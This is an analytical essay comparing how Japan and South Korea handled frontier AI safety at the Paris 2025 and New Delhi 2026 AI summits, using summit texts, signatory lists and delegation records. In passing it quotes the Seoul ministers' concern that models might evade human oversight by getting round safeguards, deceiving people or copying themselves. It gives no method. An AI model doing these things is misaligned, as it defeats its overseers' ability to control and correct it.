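# Japan and South Korea at the Paris 2025 and New Delhi 2026 AI summits

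## What Japan and South Korea had agreed to before Paris

The AI summits are intergovernmental meetings on artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea and the UK hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024. France and India hosted the third in Paris in February 2025, and India hosted the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. *AI Diplomacy*, a page by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes Japan as an active participant in the whole series. South Korea also took part in all four.

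The summit series has no treaty or permanent secretariat, so each host largely decides what its meeting is about. The British wanted to discuss the dangers of the most capable AI models, and they capped attendance at 100 people from about 30 countries. France brought more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries to Paris and focused mostly on innovation, investment and access. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *France's AI Action Summit*, described this as a move from safety to "action", meaning AI adoption. Japan and South Korea had both endorsed the earlier agenda. Judging whether they kept to it after the hosts changed the focus requires knowing exactly what they had accepted, which by May 2024 was fairly specific.

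The summit texts that Japan and South Korea agreed to before Paris were not legally binding. No parliament ratifies such texts, and no court can enforce them. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, governments "resolve", "affirm" and "encourage". They promise to act "as appropriate" and leave each country free to classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws. The declaration ends with a list of the countries represented, not with signatures, and New Zealand, which was not on that list, joined almost a year later. The texts still have some value as evidence because they record what a government was willing to say in public alongside others, which lets readers notice if it is later silent on the same point.

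### Frontier safety and its neighbours

The Bletchley governments defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This definition depends on which models are the most advanced at the time, so the frontier models of 2023 no longer qualify. Frontier safety means preventing severe harm from such models. The usual examples are large cyberattacks, help with building weapons, and systems that escape human control.

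AI ethics deals with different harms, such as a recruitment tool that discriminates against women or a public agency that cannot explain an automated decision. Most of these harms do not require a frontier model. The Bletchley Declaration treats ethics and frontier safety separately. One paragraph covers fairness, bias, privacy and transparency, and calls all of these issues "critically important". The next covers the "particular safety risks" at the frontier.

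Security can mean protecting AI systems from thieves and hackers, or protecting a country from hostile uses of AI. It overlaps with frontier safety when the model that could be stolen is dangerous. Adoption means getting companies, hospitals and ministries to use AI. Inclusion is about who has access to models, computing power and training, especially in the developing countries that diplomats call the Global South, and about whether AI works in languages other than English. A government can pursue all of these together, but they compete for space at a two-day summit and in a final text of a few pages.

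Diplomats constantly use the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", often without referring to frontier risk. It appears in the title of a March 2024 UN General Assembly resolution on using AI for sustainable development, which 123 countries co-sponsored, including China. A minister who uses the phrase alone has therefore not said anything about catastrophic harm.

### Bletchley and Seoul

Japan and South Korea were among the 28 countries that, along with the European Union, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". The governments said this harm could come from deliberate misuse or from models that do not do what people intend, and they expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies that included safety testing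 and more openness from developers.

A smaller group went further the next day. According to the chair's statement, which the UK government published as *Safety Testing* (2023), the EU and ten countries, including Japan and South Korea, met ten AI companies and laboratories to discuss government testing of new models. None of the companies was Japanese or Korean. The governments recognised that they had an "increasing role" in making sure that outsiders evaluate frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release, for dangers to national security and public safety.

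South Korea helped widen the agenda at the AI Seoul Summit. President Yoon Suk Yeol and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, chaired an online session of leaders on 21 May 2024. Ten countries, again including Japan, and the EU adopted the summit's *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024), which called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals". The vocabulary of the Paris summit was therefore already present at a meeting that people remember as one of the two safety summits, and neither Tokyo nor Seoul needed to change its position to use it in 2025. But the leaders also attached a statement on the science of AI safety, which backed government safety institutes and announced a "shared ambition" to link them in an international network. The Asia Business Daily reported that Yoon particularly favoured the network.

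Ministers met in person the following day. Ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the EU agreed to the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), the text that matters most for what came later. They named two kinds of severe risk. A model might "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or it might "evade human oversight", for example by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying itself without permission. The ministers admitted that they needed more evidence about highly autonomous systems, but also acknowledged the "necessity" of preventing these systems' misuse or misalignment.

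The ministers then turned to thresholds. A threshold is a level of capability, set in advance by a government or company, at which a model poses a severe danger unless someone adds protection. A hypothetical example is the point where a model lets a person with no training in biology produce a dangerous pathogen. Setting a threshold takes more than testing what the model knows, and the ministers listed its safeguards, its resistance to attack, its foreseeable misuse and the setting in which people deploy it as factors that might count. Two developers could test the same ability and still disagree about whether a product reaches the threshold, which is a good reason for governments to want a common one.

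The ministers did not set the thresholds in Seoul. They planned to identify them, along with the capabilities that could create severe risks, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France. This was the main work left for the Paris summit. The ministers also looked forward to the final version of an independent scientific report on advanced AI, which experts were to finish before the same summit.

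In its closing press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), the UK government wrote of countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers' own wording is weaker. They stated a plan and an ambition, and did not assign any country to draft anything. Still, Japan and South Korea had both agreed on the subject and roughly when to return to it. China joined the discussions in Seoul but is not among the signatories.

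The same statement also deals at length with adoption and inclusion. The ministers supported the use of AI in manufacturing, logistics and finance, easier access to AI resources for small firms and start-ups, low-power chips, and joint research and training with developing countries. At the close, South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, praised the progress on safety and promised to share "successful cases of low-power AI chips". Talk of adoption or inclusion in Paris would therefore be little evidence, by itself, of a change in position. It matters more whether the passages on weapons, oversight and thresholds were kept.

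### The companies' promises

The two host governments also announced a set of company promises called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). The policy archive AGORA reproduces the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies each promised to publish, by the Paris summit, a safety framework for severe risks. Each was to set thresholds beyond which the risk from a model would be "intolerable", check how close its models came to them, and explain in advance what it would do if a model crossed one. In the extreme case, the company promised not to develop or deploy the model at all. The promises are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds.

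Two of the sixteen companies, Naver and Samsung Electronics, were South Korean, and none was Japanese. Naver runs South Korea's leading search engine and trains its own language models. Under the commitments, companies should take advice on thresholds from their "home governments" where appropriate, and should give trusted bodies, including those governments, details too sensitive to publish. The South Korean government could therefore ask two companies about their conduct, while the Japanese government had to influence developers through other channels.

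*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organisation METR, lists twelve companies that had published frontier safety policies by March 2025. The list includes Naver but not Samsung, the other Korean firm that had made the promises.

### The Hiroshima AI Process and the two institutes

Japan worked mainly through the Hiroshima AI Process, which it started in May 2023, while it held the presidency of the G7 group of large democratic economies, to agree on rules for generative AI. The G7 issued a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers on 30 October 2023, two days before Bletchley opened, as the timeline in CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* shows. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is voluntary and consists of eleven actions. The first says developers should test for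 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for offensive cyber capabilities and for models that copy themselves. It also covers bias, privacy and disinformation, and later actions deal with watermarks, personal data and the use of AI against climate change. The code includes frontier safety but is not mainly about it, so someone who praises the code may be referring to any part of it. It sets no thresholds and does not commit developers to withholding a model. In May 2024 Japan launched the Friends Group, a voluntary group of governments that support the process. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) listed 49 countries and regions at the start, including South Korea, which had no seat when the G7 agreed the code because it is not a member. A framework for developers to report publicly on how they apply the code followed in early 2025.

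Japan also moved quickly to set up a safety institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI. The economy ministry, METI, announced it on 14 February 2024 in *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024). The institute sits inside a technology agency under the ministry. Its first tasks were to examine standards and methods for evaluating AI safety and to work with its British and American counterparts. These tasks fell well short of testing frontier models before release, and the staff was small, at roughly 30 in December 2025 according to The Legal Wire. The institute, which abbreviates its name to J-AISI, said in slides from August 2025 that it followed from the Hiroshima AI Process and the Bletchley summit (J-AISI, 2025). In its July 2026 slides, it mentioned only Hiroshima (J-AISI, 2026). Bletchley may have been cut only to shorten the slide, but the omission fits a Japanese habit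 of treating Hiroshima as central and the summits as an addition to it.

South Korea's institute came directly out of the Seoul summit. Lee announced it at a press briefing after the ministers' session, as Daum reported in *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI*. ETRI is a state-funded electronics research institute. The safety institute opened on 27 November 2024, and its work covered frontier risk from the start. Its launch release, *AI Safety Institute launched as Korea's AI Research Hub* (2024), lists human misuse of AI and the "potential loss of control over AI" as part of its field. The institute also had an industrial policy role. Its first director, Kim Myung-joo, said at the launch ceremony that it was "not a regulatory body" and would help Korean companies by reducing risks that hold back their competitiveness. It signed a cooperation agreement with a consortium of 24 organisations,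 including Naver and Samsung Electronics. The international network of safety institutes that the leaders had called for in May had started work six days before the institute opened, with both Japan and South Korea as members.

### Four tests

Japan and South Korea thus came to Paris with a record on both sides of the question. Which side they leaned towards there and in New Delhi can be seen in whom they sent, what their delegates said, what they signed, and what they paid for or organised.

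**Rank of the delegation.** A government would count as keeping frontier safety on the agenda if its leader or a senior minister raised severe risks at the summit, or if the head of its safety institute had a prominent place in the delegation. It would count as going along with the turn to adoption if it sent a high-ranking party of industry officials and executives looking for business. This is the weakest of the four because rank alone measures how much a government cares about the summit or its host. The Seoul baseline is also uneven. Yoon co-chaired, while Prime Minister Kishida Fumio sent a video message and Japan planned to send a parliamentary vice-minister, a junior post, to the ministers' session, according to the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Prime Minister Kishida's Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session*.

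In a speech, the sign to look for is a specific mention of weapons, large cyberattacks, loss of control, thresholds, or the companies' commitments. A speech about investment, use and access without one counts as going along, even if the speaker calls for safe, secure and trustworthy AI. But the standard should be no higher than it was in 2024. In the ministry's summary of his message to the Seoul summit, Kishida called deeper discussion of AI safety essential and promised work on safety evaluation, but the summary mentions no particular catastrophic risk; the summit's strong language was in its documents.

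A government keeps frontier safety on the agenda if it signs a text that continues the Seoul work, or if it signs a weaker one and says publicly what is missing. Refusing to sign because of what is missing would be even stronger evidence that it is doing so. Signing a text that omits severe risks and thresholds, without comment, counts as going along. Because dozens of governments negotiate such a text and the host drafts it, signing without comment shows acquiescence more than conviction.

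Initiatives and resources, such as money, staff and events, are harder to offer for show because they cost something. Support for model testing, the network of safety institutes or shared thresholds would count toward frontier safety. Data centres, training schemes and business partnerships, however useful, would count toward adoption and inclusion. Japan's work on the Hiroshima AI Process has to be judged case by case, because the code covers both. It counts toward frontier safety where Japan pressed developers on the dangerous capabilities in the code's first action, and much less where the aim was to add members to the Friends Group.

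## The Paris statement and why the United States and United Kingdom refused it

The Paris summit ended on 11 February 2025 with a joint text, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), referred to here as the Paris statement. Japan and South Korea signed it, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not, although both had agreed to the Bletchley and Seoul texts. The statement has six numbered paragraphs and is not binding, and a footnote limits it to civil uses of AI.

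Governments could read the text of the Paris statement before they met. *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, published a draft dated 30 January, and the Council of the European Union (2025) sent member states a copy on 7 February. All of them had voted for the text by then, according to the Council's *End of written procedure* (2025). The paragraph on safety is identical in the leaked draft, the Council's copy and the final statement, so a government unhappy with it had at least a few days to object publicly.

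### What the governments agreed

In the first two paragraphs, the governments tie AI to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, favour open AI models and promise to help developing countries build their own AI capacity. They also call for AI that is "ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", but the surrounding text does not link this stock phrase to severe harm.

The third paragraph, the longest, begins by listing earlier international work on AI, including the Hiroshima AI Process, so Japan could point to its own project in the text. It then sets out the governments' six priorities: wider access to AI; AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical and, again, "safe, secure and trustworthy"; innovation without market concentration; good effects on jobs; environmental sustainability; and closer coordination of AI governance.

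The largest initiative in the same paragraph is a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, which is to support shared data, models, computing power and training. Its founding members were France, Germany, Finland, Slovenia, Kenya, Nigeria, Morocco, Chile and India, but not Japan or South Korea. The governments noted that a summit had discussed energy for the first time, and they welcomed an observatory at the International Energy Agency. The agency's head promised to launch it on 10 April, according to Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations*. The governments also backed a network of observatories to study how AI changes workplaces and training.

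The statement sets no target for energy use or employment. France did more on energy outside the statement by launching a coalition for environmentally sustainable AI with two UN agencies. The coalition had 91 partners, including ten countries, according to the French ecology ministry's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025).

Safety comes up in the fourth paragraph as one of eight subjects on which the governments want a "global reflection". The others are sustainable development, innovation, human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity, consumer protection and intellectual property. The governments also reaffirm plans for a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel.

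Only the fifth paragraph is about safety, and it is three sentences long. The governments first write that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", a phrase that technology companies mostly use for dealing with abusive content. They then commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits for progress on AI safety and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". To "note" something in a diplomatic text is to acknowledge that it exists, which is weaker than welcoming it and much weaker than promising to enforce it. Finally, they promise to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity", which roughly means disinformation, and to continue work on transparency. Disinformation is the only risk they promise to address anywhere in the statement.

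The sixth paragraph lists later meetings, such as a summit in Kigali and an ethics forum in Thailand. None of them is about frontier models.

In the body of the Paris statement, "safety" appears four times, once as part of the Bletchley summit's name. "Inclusive" also appears four times, or five with the title. "Risk" appears once, as "risks", and "frontier", "security" and "threshold" do not appear. Word counts are a crude measure, since governments can write about bioweapons without using the word "frontier", but a full reading gives the same result.

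The governments at Seoul had deferred their work on thresholds to Paris, but the Paris statement contains no proposals, no new date and no mention that proposals had been planned. It also omits chemical and biological weapons, the loss of human oversight, the government safety institutes, and the scientific report on advanced AI that the Seoul ministers had looked forward to. CSIS notes that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues had released that report a week before the summit.

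The hosts seem to have chosen to leave out catastrophic risks. Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit for France, had dismissed them as "science fiction", according to Transformer. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the London defence think tank RUSI, cites a report in The Times that the US had insisted on no mention of existential risk, the environment or the United Nations. But the January draft already had nothing on existential risk and plenty on the environment and the UN, as did the final text. If the US did make these demands, France met only the one that already matched its draft.

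### Who signed

News reports put the number of signatories between 57 and 64, mainly because the French presidency published two lists. The signatory list in the Élysée's English release of the *Statement* (2025) has 73 numbered lines. Estonia appears twice, Cambodia is absent, and the last 15 lines are organisations, including the OECD, the university Sciences Po and the AI company Hugging Face. Removing the organisations and the duplicate Estonia leaves 57 countries. *Expert Comment*, a University of Oxford article by Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, gives the same figure for the states.

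The corrected list has 60 names: 58 countries, including Cambodia and the Vatican, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. Both the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025) and the official website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) carry this list, so 60 is the best figure for the total.

The higher numbers are harder to trace. CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs. Climate Action counted 61 countries plus the two unions, for a total of 63. HRD, a trade magazine for personnel managers, gave 64 in *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. The uncorrected list has the European Commission on line 61 and the Council of Europe on line 64, so some writers may have stopped counting at different lines, but this is a guess.

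Japan is number 26 and South Korea number 49 on both lists. Besides the US and the UK, four governments that had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration are on neither list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. The lists do not show whether these four refused or never replied, but either way a government could stay off the list without attracting much press coverage.

### Washington's refusal

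The United States gave no official reason for not signing, as Agence Europe's *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* reported. The usual explanation comes from Vice President JD Vance's speech on the last day. *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025) quotes him as saying he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and warning that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He added that this did not mean all safety concerns "go out the window", according to The Daily Signal's *Vance Outlines Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (2025).

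In his speech, Vance attacked European law more than he attacked the Paris statement. According to CSIS, his targets were the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, and its data protection rules. The statement does not contain the word "regulation" or ask any government to pass a law. Tasioulas and colleagues point out that Vance also wanted AI to help workers and criticised the power of large technology firms, which matches the statement's priorities on jobs and market concentration.

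Other reports suggest that the Americans disliked the statement's diplomatic vocabulary. An official from a signatory country who was present for the negotiations told the Financial Times that the language on multilateralism had put the Americans off (*US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*). CSIS also cites the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. These accounts are consistent with what Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK's safety institute, told Transformer before the summit, which was that signing such a draft would not be in the new administration's interests. In none of these accounts did the US refuse because the text was too weak on severe risks. The US did sign the New Delhi declaration a year later.

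### London's refusal

A British government spokesperson said the government agreed with much of the statement but found that it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address "harder questions" about national security. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. "This isn't about the US," a spokesman said, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025). Five months later, Twycross (2025), a minister, gave the same explanation when writing to a member of the House of Lords who had asked about the decision.

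Some doubted the British government's explanation that the statement was too vague. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to see what in the statement the government disagreed with. The trade body UKAI welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. Tasioulas and colleagues thought that the UK was aligning itself with the United States and also wanted lighter regulation than the EU. The official account is hardest to reconcile with a Financial Times report in which a person close to the government suggested that the wording was "too restrictive", unless different people in government objected to different parts.

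Still, the security argument was probably more than an excuse. The statement has no passage on national security, so the complaint was accurate. Days after the summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. RUSI also quotes the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, who had described losing control of advanced AI as "catastrophic". Britain signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit, which would be odd if it had adopted the American objections.

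The UK did not complain that the thresholds had disappeared. "National security" can include bioweapons and large cyberattacks, but it can equally mean hostile states and military secrets. The UK therefore came closer than the US to refusing on frontier safety grounds, but did not quite do so.

### How researchers and analysts judged the text

People who worry about catastrophic risk were scathing about the summit and its statement. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, called the failure to address such risk "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considered the text worse than nothing and a betrayal of Bletchley and Seoul. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". *'Devoid of any meaning'* (Davies,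 2025) reported that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, blamed the refusals on the weakness of the declaration. His explanation fits the British government's stated reasons but does not explain the United States' refusal.

Many critics were concerned about other harms. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told Davies that the text did not adequately address real-world risks and harms, and he would have liked more discussion of access to computing power for small and medium-sized countries. Gaia Marcus, the director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, made both kinds of complaint in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*. She said the governments had not built on earlier safety commitments and had created no means of holding companies to account, a concern that extends well beyond frontier models.

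Tasioulas and his Oxford colleagues disagreed with the safety camp. They welcomed the move away from what they called "AI safety" rhetoric about existential threats, and preferred the statement's attention to human rights, sustainability and work. Like the safety camp, they thought the summit was a missed opportunity, but their reason was that democracies had failed to agree on regulation. Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital cared less about the text than about the new institutions, especially Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI. He told Computer Weekly that "statements and handshakes and warm words" mattered little next to money and delivery.

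The objection most relevant to Japan and South Korea is about the venue. Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed that the French had "excised" risk from the programme, leaving researchers and companies to present their work on security threats and safety frameworks outside the official summit, in hotels around Paris. But he did not want the subject forced back into the next summit, in India. He argued that mixing frontier risk with inclusion and growth would produce diluted texts on all of them, and that a smaller process devoted to security had a better chance of keeping the US involved. If that is right, a government could say little about frontier safety at a summit and still take it seriously elsewhere, but it would have to show the work it was doing there.

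### What a signature proves

There is little reason to treat a signature on the Paris statement as good evidence of commitment to frontier safety, because governments that cared about the subject were not clearly much more likely to sign than governments that did not. The two best-known refusers, the United States and the United Kingdom, had nearly opposite complaints. The United States seems to have objected to regulation and multilateral language, while the United Kingdom objected that the text contained too little on governance and security. A government that shared the British view might have refused to sign, or it might have signed because a weak text seemed better than none.

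Safety advocates disagreed about whether governments should sign the statement. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign, according to CSIS, and the analyst Peter Wildeford wrote in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that he was glad the US and UK had stayed out. But Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact told the BBC that the refusal put Britain's credibility on safe AI at risk. China, which was competing with the US at the frontier, and Monaco, which was not, both signed, but their signatures are almost no evidence of what either thinks of dangerous models.

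One could reply that signing was risky for an American ally, and so reveals more than a safe act would. Japan and South Korea both depend on the United States for their defence and export heavily to it. The Trump administration had just decided on tariffs on steel and aluminium. In Paris, Vance warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies and against AI deals with authoritarian regimes, and China had signed the statement. According to Worldcrunch, the statement was the first international document that governments had drafted since Trump's return to office. Nobody yet knew how the United States would treat countries that signed such documents without it.

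Signing probably did Japan and South Korea little harm. Australia, Canada, Germany, Italy and Poland also signed, so neither country stood out. The threats in Vance's speech were about rules for American companies and partnerships with hostile states, and the statement commits no one to either. Refusing also carried diplomatic risks. LBC reported that Britain's decision risked looking like a snub to President Macron, and India, as co-chair and next host, had reason to care who signed.

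Even if Japan and South Korea defied Washington by signing, their signatures would not be evidence that they support frontier safety. A government that defies an ally to sign a text shows that it values what is in the text, or at least its relations with the hosts. The Paris statement is about access, inclusion, sustainability and international cooperation, so defying Washington to sign it would suggest a stronger attachment to the French and Indian agenda.

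Governments could put more on the record than their signatures. *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, described the statement as building on Bletchley and Seoul, which somewhat overstates the continuity. It also reported that Australian officials had worked on the companies' frontier safety commitments and the scientific report during the summit process, and had attended a meeting of the international network of safety institutes in Paris. This work is better evidence of Australia's interest in frontier safety than its signature.

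## Japan and South Korea in Paris, February 2025

South Korea's science ministry publicised what its minister did in Paris, so South Korea's part in the summit is fairly easy to follow. The Japanese records are much thinner, and the most informative one dates from six days before the summit opened.

### The Korean delegation

Yoo Sang-im, the minister of science and ICT, led the Korean delegation. His predecessor, Lee Jong-ho, had spoken for South Korea at the ministers' session in Seoul. The National Assembly had impeached President Yoon in December 2024 over his declaration of martial law. The impeachment suspended him from office, and the finance minister was acting president. The change from a president in Seoul to a minister in Paris is therefore not evidence that the government had lost interest.

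The Korea Times' *Samsung, Naver executives to attend AI Action Summit in Paris next week* also listed Ko Hak-soo, who chaired the Personal Information Protection Commission, South Korea's privacy regulator; Naver's chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon; and Samsung Electronics' chief technical officer, Cheun Kyung-whoon, who planned to look at industry trends there. Bae Kyung-hoon, the president of LG's AI research arm, had been invited. Kim Myung-joo, the head of the safety institute, is not on the list, although he may have travelled separately. Judged by rank, a minister accompanied by three technology executives and a privacy regulator looks more like a party interested in adoption than in severe risks.

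Two of the companies, Naver and Samsung, had promised at the Seoul summit to publish their frameworks for severe risks by the Paris summit. Samsung had apparently not done so, since it was still missing from METR's list in March. Yoo travelled with a Samsung executive, which gave him an easy opportunity to bring up the commitments, in public or in private.

### Electricity and low-power chips

Yoo spoke on 10 February in a high-level session called "Scaling a Competitive and Sustainable AI Ecosystem Worldwide". The other speakers were Kim Sang-hyup, director-general of the Global Green Growth Institute (GGGI), an intergovernmental organisation based in Seoul; Lisa Su, who runs the American chip designer AMD; Aiman Ezzat of the consultancy Capgemini; Roxanne Varza of Station F, a start-up campus in Paris; and Nyalleng Moorosi, a researcher at the DAIR institute (GGGI, 2025). Kim spoke about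 AI and the climate, and GGGI joined France's coalition for sustainable AI at the summit.

Yoo talked mainly about electricity. According to The Asia Business Daily's *At AI Summit, Korea Raises Low-Power Technology Issue*, he told the session that the world's AI systems already use about as much power as an entire country and that, in some studies, this could grow as much as tenfold. The article does not name the country, and electricity use varies so much between countries that the comparison means little without a name.

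His answer was South Korea's plan to develop AI chips that combine high performance with low power use. He then presented other Korean policies as contributions to sustainable AI, starting with the AI Basic Act, a framework law that the newspaper called the second of its kind in the world. He also described a National AI Computing Center that the government and companies were to set up that year, AI education from primary school to expert level, and a Digital Inclusion Act. He proposed that countries cooperate on sustainable AI.

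The newspaper's account of the speech contains nothing about weapons, large cyberattacks, loss of control, thresholds or the companies' commitments. By the test for speeches, Yoo went along with the turn to adoption. But the organisers had put him in a session on competitiveness and sustainability, where pathogens would have been off topic. Lee had already promoted Korean low-power chips at the Seoul summit, so Yoo did not pick up the theme to please the French. Such chips are also good business for South Korea, whose companies make much of the memory that AI processors need.

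Still, South Korea had more reason than almost any other participant to raise the unfinished work from Seoul, because it had co-hosted the meeting at which ministers planned to develop proposals on thresholds before the French summit. Britain, the other host, at least complained that the Paris statement did not deal properly with national security. South Korea was as well placed as Britain to ask what had happened to the proposals, but the account of Yoo's speech does not mention him asking.

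Yoo also met Lynn Parker of the White House's science and technology policy office, the EU vice-president whose portfolio includes technology and security, and Singapore's digital minister. He and Parker reviewed their countries' cooperation in science and compared AI policies. According to the Asia Business Daily, the talks covered joint technology development, mutual recognition of standards, and collaboration under Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Under mutual recognition, each side accepts products that meet the other's standards, which mostly helps exporters. Governments could extend the idea to safety tests of AI models, but the article does not suggest that these officials discussed doing so.

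### The bid to lead the network of institutes

Before leaving for Paris, Yoo announced a plan much closer to frontier safety. South Korea would use the summit to propose taking over leadership of the international network of AI safety institutes. The journalist Choonsik Yoo (2025) reported the plan for the news service MLex on 4 February in *South Korea seeks to lead global AI safety institute network, minister says*. The network then had ten members and was less than three months old.

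Two institutes can test how much the same model helps with hacking and get different results because they give it different tools, instructions or numbers of attempts. Agreeing on methods is slow technical work, and the country leading such a network has some influence over which methods the members compare first. It could put dangerous capabilities ahead of, say, how well models handle smaller languages, but it could not make a company hand over a model or another member adopt its tests.

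The timing of the Korean announcement was sensible because it was unclear whether the Trump administration would want to keep leading the network, whose first meeting the Biden administration had hosted in San Francisco in November 2024. A week after the announcement, Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. South Korea had its own institute and had recently hosted a summit, so it was a plausible replacement if the United States lost interest.

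South Korea probably had mixed motives for the bid. The MLex article connects it to the country's wish for a larger part in international debates on AI governance. Yoo also said he intended to expand discussions with the Japanese government about a proposed Asia-Pacific forum on innovation, which has no obvious connection with dangerous models. Mixed motives do not count heavily against the bid, since a government can want the status of leading a safety network and also want the network to do its job. But they make it hard to tell from the bid alone what South Korea would have asked the network to do.

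South Korea had an obvious opportunity to make the offer in Paris, where the network held a meeting that Australian officials attended, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Yoo could also have raised it in his meetings with the United States, the EU and Singapore, which all belonged to the network and whose support a candidate for the leadership would have wanted. But The Asia Business Daily's account of those meetings mentions neither the network nor the bid, so although South Korea intended to make the offer, it is unclear whether Yoo raised it or how the others replied.

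### Japan's delegation

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which does much of the government's work on the Hiroshima AI Process, sent a parliamentary vice-minister to each of the two earlier summits. Komori Takuo went to Bletchley Park (*Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, KOMORI Takuo's Participation*, 2023). Nishida Shoji went to Seoul, where he spoke about Japan's new institute in the AI safety session (*Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation*, 2024).

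The main Japanese records that mention the Paris summit do not establish who led Japan's delegation or what that person said on stage. A Cabinet Office document from the week before notes only that Japan would attend. The overview of AI diplomacy by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs notes only that Japan took an active part in all four summits, with the aim of contributing to international AI governance. The test of rank therefore gives no result for Japan, and the test for speeches has to rely on what Japan planned to say.

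Japan would attend the Paris summit and planned to speak there about further promoting the Hiroshima AI Process, given that its reporting framework was about to begin operating, according to Adachi Masashi, a state minister (the rank below full minister) at the communications ministry. He submitted these remarks in writing to a meeting in Tokyo on 4 February, where two advisory panels approved a report on AI legislation. They are recorded in the Japanese Cabinet Office's minutes, *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025).

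Adachi listed Paris among the efforts to win support for Hiroshima. In January he had attended a meeting with the digital ministers of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries. They had agreed to cooperate on language models for the region's languages and on an ASEAN network for AI safety, and to make ASEAN's AI guide compatible with the Hiroshima code. A meeting of the Friends Group in Tokyo followed Paris at the end of February. He ended the list by promising that Japan would lead international discussions towards safe, secure and trustworthy AI, then turned to the government's domestic guidelines for AI businesses.

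Others at the meeting took safety testing seriously, at least as an institutional matter. Takeuchi Shinji, a parliamentary vice-minister at METI, wanted Japan's safety institute to become a hub for work on evaluation methods at home and abroad. Matsuo Yutaka, the University of Tokyo professor who chaired both panels, praised the institute for its reports on safety evaluation and its discussions with foreign counterparts. One panel member argued that the state's duty to protect people's lives and rights could sometimes outweigh short-term innovation.

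Members named disinformation, discrimination, breaches of privacy and fraud as harms. According to the minutes, nobody mentioned weapons, cyberattacks or the loss of control over AI. Taira Masaaki, the digital minister, repeated the government's aim of making Japan the most AI-friendly country in the world. The meeting shows how officials were thinking about AI in the week before the summit, although a domestic meeting about legislation was not the natural place to discuss bioweapons.

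Japan had time to prepare a more pointed contribution for Paris. French officials had explained the summit's priorities at regular talks between the two countries, according to the communications ministry's *Outcomes of 23rd Japan-France ICT Policy Consultations* (2024), published that December.

Some safety work with a Japanese connection featured at an official side event in Paris on 11 February, hosted by Inria, the French computing research institute. The event covered the results of SAFE, a project on the safety of generative AI run by experts of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body. It also dealt with GPAI's integration into the OECD. *SAFE Project Outcomes* (2025) reports on the event and comes from NICT, the Japanese state institute that houses GPAI's expert centre in Tokyo. This work counts only a little under the test of initiatives, because the safety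 of generative AI covers everything from wrong answers to instructions for nerve agents.

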